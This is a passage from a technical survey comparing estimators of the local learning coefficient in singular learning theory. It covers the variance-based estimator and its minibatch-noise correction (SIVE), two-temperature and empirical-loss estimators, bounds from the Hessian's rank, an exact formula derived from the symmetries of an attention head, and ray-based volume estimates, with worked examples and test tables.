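t² Var[K] ≈ λ − (m − 1)/log t − (m − 1)/(log t)².

Imai therefore proposed the estimator

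λ̂_V = (nβ)² Var[L_n(w)]

where the variance is over the tempered posterior. Adding a constant to the loss changes neither the posterior nor the variance, so the formula needs no baseline.

On the quadratic bowl, nβ times the loss in each direction is half the square of a standard normal variable, and so has variance ½. The directions are independent, so their variances add up to d/2, which is the correct learning coefficient.

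Removing the baseline also removes some of the errors described earlier. Memorising noisy labels raises the average-loss estimate by lowering the baseline, which the variance formula doesn't contain at all. For the regular model with 200 unknown means, the variance estimate is exactly 100 with a flat prior, whereas the average-loss estimate measured from w* averages 93. The fluctuation from one training sample to another is also half as large. This is because differentiating the random term in Watanabe's theorem, which is proportional to 1/√β, introduces a factor of one half. (Imai's proof of convergence takes for granted that the derivative of the remainder is small too.)

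But estimating a variance takes many more draws than estimating a mean. With m = 1, λ = 100 and 100 independent draws, the sample variance is typically off by about 14 and the average by about 1. With N independent draws, the relative error of the variance estimate never falls below √(2/N), however large λ is, so 5% accuracy takes at least 800 draws, whereas the average reaches it with four when λ = 100.

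Imai tested the estimator on a mixture of two normal distributions, using data from a single standard normal, for which λ = 3/4. Over 1,000 simulated datasets of each size, the mean estimate fell from 0.835 with 50 samples to 0.764 with 1,000, while the standard deviation stayed near 0.14. He also tested it on reduced-rank regression, which is equivalent to a two-layer linear network. For 15 combinations of model rank and true rank, with exact coefficients from 5.5 to 17.5, the average estimates over 100 datasets were within 2.5% of the exact values. They were slightly low in all ten cases where the model's rank exceeded the true rank. These tests used the full dataset at every draw.

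### What the penalty does to the variance

With the localization penalty, a quadratic direction contributes ½f_i to the average-loss estimate, where f_i = nβκ_i/(nβκ_i + γ). *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, by Yingjia Cai, derives the corresponding contribution to the variance estimate, which is ½f_i² at a minimum of the loss. A direction at the threshold nβκ_i = γ therefore counts for one eighth instead of one quarter, and the contribution of directions well below the threshold shrinks faster as κ_i decreases.

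This makes the variance estimate a poorer count of curved directions, but comparing it with the average-loss estimate helps show whether the penalty dominates. Their ratio is Σf_i²/Σf_i, a weighted average of the fractions f_i. A ratio near 1 means that the directions in the count lie well above the threshold, and a ratio near 0 means that they lie well below it. For the two heads in the earlier example, whose order came out wrong at γ = 200, the average-loss estimates are 35 and 44 and the variance estimates are 2.4 and 39. The ratios are therefore 0.07 and 0.88, and the first is a clear warning that the penalty dominates. Both estimates come from the same chain, so the check needs no second run with a different γ.

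At a checkpoint on a slope, the ratio is harder to interpret, because a slope lowers the average-loss estimate and raises the variance estimate.

### Removing minibatch noise

A minibatch loss is the true loss at w plus a random error. When a program averages these losses over a long chain, the errors cancel. In a variance they add up:

variance of the minibatch losses = Var[L_n(w)] + average variance of the error

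Suppose the losses of individual samples have a standard deviation of 1 and batches contain 500 samples. Multiplied by (nβ)², the error term adds 1.8 to the estimate at nβ = 30 but about ten million at nβ = 72,000, regardless of the chain's length.

Cai estimates this term and subtracts it. The Shift-Invariant Variance Estimator (SIVE) evaluates the loss at each recorded state on N independent minibatches. Let S² be the sample variance, across states, of the N-batch averages, and let v_m be the sample variance of the N losses at state m. Then

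SIVE = (nβ)² (S² − average of v_m/N).

Differences between batches at one state can come only from noise, so v_m/N estimates how much noise remains in that state's average.

Cai proves that SIVE is unbiased for (nβ)² times the sample variance of the true losses at the states the chain visited. The result holds even if the noise varies between states and the chain has not settled, but it requires the evaluation batches to be independent of everything that moves the chain. The usual SGLD program violates this condition because it computes the loss and the gradient from the same batch.

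The theorem doesn't cover the chain's path. If the chain has barely left w*, its losses have almost no variance, so SIVE is an unbiased estimate of a number near zero. Step-size error, gradient noise in the updates, the penalty and any slope at w* also remain as problems. Setting negative estimates to zero, as Cai does in the toy experiments, biases the results upward.

The corrected estimate is also imprecise. With λ = 100, nβ = 72,000, the same noise, and 70,000 recorded states, each evaluated on 512 batches of 64 samples, SIVE subtracts about 158,000 and leaves a random error of about 850. The same number of forward passes could instead evaluate 2,300 states on all million samples, with no minibatch noise. If those states were independent, the error would be about 3.

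### Tests of the corrected variance

Cai first used the losses u² and u²v², both with λ = 1/2, and added a hidden constant and artificial noise. Each estimate used five runs with exact gradients, nβ = 10,000 and γ = 0.25.

| Estimator | u² | u²v² |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss, exact baseline, no noise | 0.528 ± 0.006 | 0.398 ± 0.042 |
| Average loss, lowest noisy reading as baseline | 11.0 ± 0.4 | 11.0 ± 0.3 |
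| Variance, uncorrected | 6.83 ± 0.03 | 6.68 ± 0.09 |
| SIVE | 0.576 ± 0.036 | 0.431 ± 0.096 |

The noise should add 6.25 to the uncorrected variance, which accounts for nearly all of its error. SIVE removes this added term, but its estimates vary more than those from the average loss with an exact baseline. It is also more sensitive to the step size. For u², a settled chain with these steps would give 0.526 from the average loss and 0.554 from the variance, because the variance squares the factor by which each direction's spread is inflated. In the earlier example, where minibatch noise in the gradient multiplied a direction's contribution by 3.6, the same noise would multiply its contribution to the variance by 13.

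For a realistic case, Cai trained five three-layer ReLU networks, each with about 100,000 weights, on the MNIST handwritten digits. At each checkpoint, Cai started five chains from the saved weights, again with nβ = 10,000. The penalty's width was proportional to the typical size of a weight, so γ changed during training. The table gives averages over the five networks.

| Epoch | Average loss, from the checkpoint | Uncorrected variance | SIVE | Share of variance due to noise |
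|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3,161 | 3,084 | 1,385 | 55.1% |
| 40 | 253 | 801 | 180 | 77.5% |
| 100 | 373 | 559 | 228 | 59.2% |

From epoch 40 to epoch 100, the uncorrected variance fell in every network while SIVE rose, so the correction reversed the apparent trend. Cai repeated the measurement at four penalty widths, and SIVE fell and then rose in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and width.

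It is much less clear that the late rise is related to the learning coefficient. When Cai subtracted the part of the loss that is linear in the weights, the late rise remained in only 3 of the 20 combinations. Cai regards the subtraction as a diagnostic rather than a measure of curvature.

The experiment also didn't need much of SIVE's procedure. For each state, Cai drew 512 batches of 64 images (32,768 in total) with replacement from a training set of 60,000. Evaluating the full training set would have taken less than twice as much computation and left no noise to correct. SIVE makes more sense for a dataset far too large to evaluate in full, but Cai tested only one small architecture on one dataset.

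### Two temperatures

Watanabe's theorem says that the average total loss is nL_n(w*) + λ/β to leading order. Subtracting the averages at two temperatures β₁ and β₂ removes the unknown loss at w*, and gives his estimator

λ̂_W = (E_β₁[nL_n] − E_β₂[nL_n]) / (1/β₁ − 1/β₂).

As β₂ approaches β₁, this becomes the derivative of the average loss, which is Imai's variance estimator. On a quadratic loss with the penalty, each direction contributes half the product of its fractions f_i at the two temperatures. Increasing β₂ therefore moves the result from the variance estimate towards the average-loss estimate.

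Choosing the gap between β₁ and β₂ involves a trade-off between variance and bias. If they are close, the formula divides a small, noisy difference by a small number. In Imai's mixture experiment with 1,000 samples, the standard deviation of the estimate was 0.89 when β₂ was 10% above β₁ and 0.14 when β₂ was twice β₁. If β₂ is very large, the samples at β₂ have nearly the lowest training loss, so the estimator in effect uses the fitted baseline that Watanabe warned against, and in a singular model the estimate is too high.

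Watanabe also proposed running a single chain at β₁ and reweighting its draws to approximate draws at β₂. In Imai's test with 50 samples and a 10% gap between β₁ and β₂, this gave 1.54 instead of 0.75. Such a large error is puzzling, because with so small a gap the result should be close to the variance estimate from the same draws, which averaged 0.835. A more basic problem is that reweighting leaves very few effective draws in large models. Going from β to 2β leaves an effective fraction of (3/4)^λ, or about 3 in 10^13 when λ = 100.

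Two separate chains avoid that problem. With β₂ = 2β₁, λ = 100 and a hundred independent draws from each chain, the sampling error is about 2.2, compared with 14 for the variance estimator. Minibatch noise also averages out, so it does not need to be subtracted. The two-temperature estimator therefore looks better than the variance estimator for a large network whose baseline is uncertain. However, a slope still raises the estimate, and both chains have to settle.

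### The empirical loss as a baseline

Takio and Suzuki object that Watanabe's estimator offers no rule for choosing the two temperatures and that Imai's is too variable. Their own estimator is

λ̂_T = (E_β[nL_n] − nT_n) / log n, with β = 1/log n.

Here T_n is the empirical loss. To compute it, one first averages the model's probability for each training output over the ordinary posterior (β = 1), then averages the negative logarithms of the results over the training samples. Since β = 1/log n, the formula is the average-loss estimator with T_n as its baseline. The difference between nT_n and nL_n(w*) stays bounded as n grows, so it goes to zero when divided by log n. The estimator therefore doesn't require knowing w* or searching for the best-fitting parameter.

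They compared the estimators on a mixture of two Poisson distributions, with 750 samples from a single Poisson distribution. The exact coefficient is 0.75.

| Estimator | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Two temperatures, β₂ = 1.5β₁ | 0.777 | 0.230 |
| Two temperatures, β₂ = 3β₁ | 0.773 | 0.106 |
| Two temperatures, β₂ = 5β₁ | 0.773 | 0.086 |
| Two temperatures, β₂ = 1,000β₁ | 0.808 | 0.085 |
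| Variance | 0.754 | 0.131 |
| Empirical loss | 0.758 | 0.066 |

The lower temperature parameter β₁ was 1/log n throughout. The row with β₂ = 1,000β₁ shows the upward bias of a nearly fitted baseline. Takio and Suzuki attribute the small spread of their estimator mainly to its denominator. The differences in the numerators vary by similar amounts, but their method divides by log n, while a method that uses two nearby temperatures divides by a much smaller number.

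Bad draws also distort the estimate less when it uses the average loss rather than the variance, because a very high loss enters an average linearly but a variance quadratically. In one faulty run on a mixture of four normal distributions with λ = 1.25, the estimate was 4.07 from the variance and 1.59 from the empirical loss. Loss spikes in an SGLD chain close to its stability limit should also distort the variance-based estimate more.

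However, this baseline requires a lot of computation for a neural network. At β = 1, nβ equals n, which for a million samples is 14 times its value at β = 1/log n, so the largest stable step size falls by about the same factor. Each draw used for T_n also needs a forward pass over all the training data. Takio and Suzuki's models had only a handful of parameters, so sampling at β = 1 and computing T_n were both easy.

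### Bounds from the rank of the Hessian

Let d₁ be the rank of the Hessian of the population loss at a minimum w*, which is the number of directions with positive curvature. Then

d₁/2 ≤ λ(w*) ≤ d₁/2 + (d − d₁)/4.

*Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) proves the lower bound at every local minimum of an analytic loss. The proof uses the splitting described at the start, λ = d₁/2 + λ_res, where λ_res is the learning coefficient of a residual loss in the other d − d₁ coordinates and can't be negative.

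The upper bound follows from the same splitting. The residual loss has no quadratic part, and it can't begin with a cubic part because that would make it negative on one side of w*. So it grows at most like the fourth power of the distance from w*. Every point within a distance proportional to δ^(1/4) has residual loss below δ, and those points fill a volume proportional to δ^((d − d₁)/4). The low-loss volume can't shrink faster than that, so λ_res is at most (d − d₁)/4.

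The linear network with two 2×2 layers has eight parameters and known coefficients, so it shows how tight the bounds are.

| Target and parameters | d₁ | Lower bound | λ | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero target, both matrices zero | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Zero target, W₁ identity, W₂ zero | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Rank-one target, one row or column of each matrix unused | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.75 |

In the last row, the loss can be written in suitable coordinates as three squares plus u²v², and it is exactly flat in the three remaining directions. The squares together contribute 3/2 to the learning coefficient, and u²v² contributes 1/2.

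In a large network, the upper bound does little to constrain λ. With a million parameters and 1,000 curved directions, λ could be anywhere from 500 to about 250,000.

The lower bound is more useful, but it requires deciding which eigenvalues are zero. Trained networks have eigenvalues of many sizes, and there may be no obvious gap between the small ones and zero. For the five curvatures between 1 and 10⁻⁷ used earlier, a cutoff of 10⁻⁴ gives a bound of 1.5, a cutoff of 10⁻⁶ gives 2, and the exact rank gives 2.5. Because of rounding, single-precision arithmetic also can't reliably distinguish an eigenvalue of 0.0005 from zero if the largest eigenvalue is 5,000.

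The soft count avoids the cutoff because it doesn't require classifying any eigenvalue as zero. Muta and Imaizumi note that MacKay's effective dimension, which is twice the soft count, never exceeds the rank. The soft count is therefore a lower bound on λ at every threshold γ/(nβ). A lower threshold makes the bound tighter but more sensitive to rounding. However, the bound holds for the population loss at a true minimum, while a program can only compute the Hessian of the training loss at the weights that training reached.

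### Exact values from known symmetries

If a model's symmetries are known, algebra can sometimes replace sampling. *Symmetries and Singularities* (Varadarajan, More and colleagues, 2026) does this for a single attention head that operates on the nodes of a graph. Only the head's query matrix A and key matrix B are trainable, both e × k, where e is the size of a node's representation. A teacher head of the same kind generates the labels, so the model can reproduce the truth.

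The attention weights depend on A and B only through the product ABᵀ, so multiplying A by any invertible k×k matrix and B by the transpose of its inverse leaves every prediction unchanged. If the teacher's product has full rank k, this symmetry gives k² exactly flat directions. The other 2ek − k² directions are curved, so λ = (2ek − k²)/2.

If the teacher's product has a lower rank r, subtracting k² gives the wrong answer, because some directions without curvature still raise the loss at fourth order. Near the teacher's weights, the loss behaves like the squared error of the product ABᵀ. Varadarajan and colleagues can therefore use a formula that Aoyagi and Watanabe published in 2005 for reduced-rank regression, and obtain

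λ = r(2e − r)/2 + ½[(e − r)(k − r) − ⌊(k − r)²/4⌋]

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The multiplicity is 2 if k − r is odd and 1 otherwise.

For example, a head with e = 64 and k = 16 has 2,048 trainable weights. With a teacher of rank 8, the Hessian has rank 960, another 192 directions are exactly flat, and the remaining 896 have zero curvature without being flat. The formula gives λ = 696. The Hessian bounds are 480 and 752, and the upper bound is reasonably close to λ.

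The symmetries of the graph itself matter less. A finite graph has finitely many relabellings of its nodes, so they create no flat directions and leave λ unchanged. Varadarajan and colleagues use them to split a key condition into separate blocks. The condition requires every small change in ABᵀ to alter the predictions to second order. Users have to check it because it depends on the data and the encoder.

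The formula for r < k applies where the unused columns of A and B are zero, and at weights that the symmetry connects to that point. Other pairs with the same product can have unused columns that cancel each other, and the paper doesn't compute the coefficients at those pairs. It contains no experiments but suggests testing SGLD and other samplers against the formula. This would extend the existing benchmarks to a model with a softmax, but it would not test losses such as w₁²w₂⁴, because near the teacher the head has the same geometry as a two-layer linear network.

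### Measuring the volume directly

The volume law suggests measuring V(δ) directly at several tolerances and taking the slope of log V against log δ. Random points are useless for this in high dimension, but a program can estimate V(δ) from rays. It picks random directions from w*, finds the distance R along each at which the excess loss reaches δ, and averages R^d. If each ray crosses the boundary only once, that average times the volume of the d-dimensional unit ball estimates V(δ).

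The identity is exact, but a finite number of rays can give an exponent that is far off. Suppose that a million-parameter loss has 1,000 directions of curvature 1 and is flat in all the others, inside a ball of radius 1. A random direction has about a thousandth of its squared length in the curved directions, so the excess loss at distance R is about 0.0005R². Once δ is well below 0.0005, practically every sampled ray reaches excess loss δ inside the ball, at a distance proportional to √δ. The measured slope is then d/2 = 500,000, while λ is 500. Nearly all of the volume lies along rays so close to the flat directions that random sampling misses them.

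A fixed set of rays can also give the wrong coefficient when none of them lies along a flat direction. For w₁²w₂⁴, the loss rises as the sixth power of the distance along almost every ray, so the rays give a slope of 2/6 as δ shrinks, although the coefficient is 1/4. Aiming more rays along the flat directions and reweighting them reduces the error but requires a good idea of where those directions are.

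One can also estimate the exponent λ without computing a volume. If points are distributed uniformly in the region where the excess loss K is below δ, the volume law with m = 1 implies that log(δ/K) averages 1/λ. When λ = 100, this average is 0.01, so a typical point has an excess loss within about 1% of δ. A 0.1% error in K then changes the logarithm by 0.001, a tenth of its average, and the estimate of λ is off by about 10%. The same relative error in K would change λ̂ by only 0.1% in the average-loss formula.

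The table compares the sampling estimators with the methods based on curvature and symmetry.

| Method | Inputs | Assumptions | Computation | Largest model in the tests above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance (Imai) | Full-data loss at each draw | Settled chain, conditions of Watanabe's theorem | One chain with many draws | Two-layer linear network |
| SIVE (Cai) | N minibatch losses at each draw | The same, plus independent evaluation batches | One chain, N extra forward passes per draw | ReLU network, about 100,000 weights |
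| Two temperatures (Watanabe) | Average loss at β₁ and β₂ | Both chains settled, same conditions | Two chains | Two-component mixtures |
| Empirical loss (Takio and Suzuki) | Average loss at 1/log n, average probabilities at β = 1 | Both chains settled, same conditions | Two chains, one of them with full-data passes | Four-component mixture |
| Hessian rank | Rank at w* | True minimum, analytic loss | Many eigenvalues | Worked examples only |
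| Symmetry (Varadarajan and colleagues) | Matrix sizes and the teacher's rank | Teacher of the same form, every change in ABᵀ visible | One formula | One attention head, without experiments |
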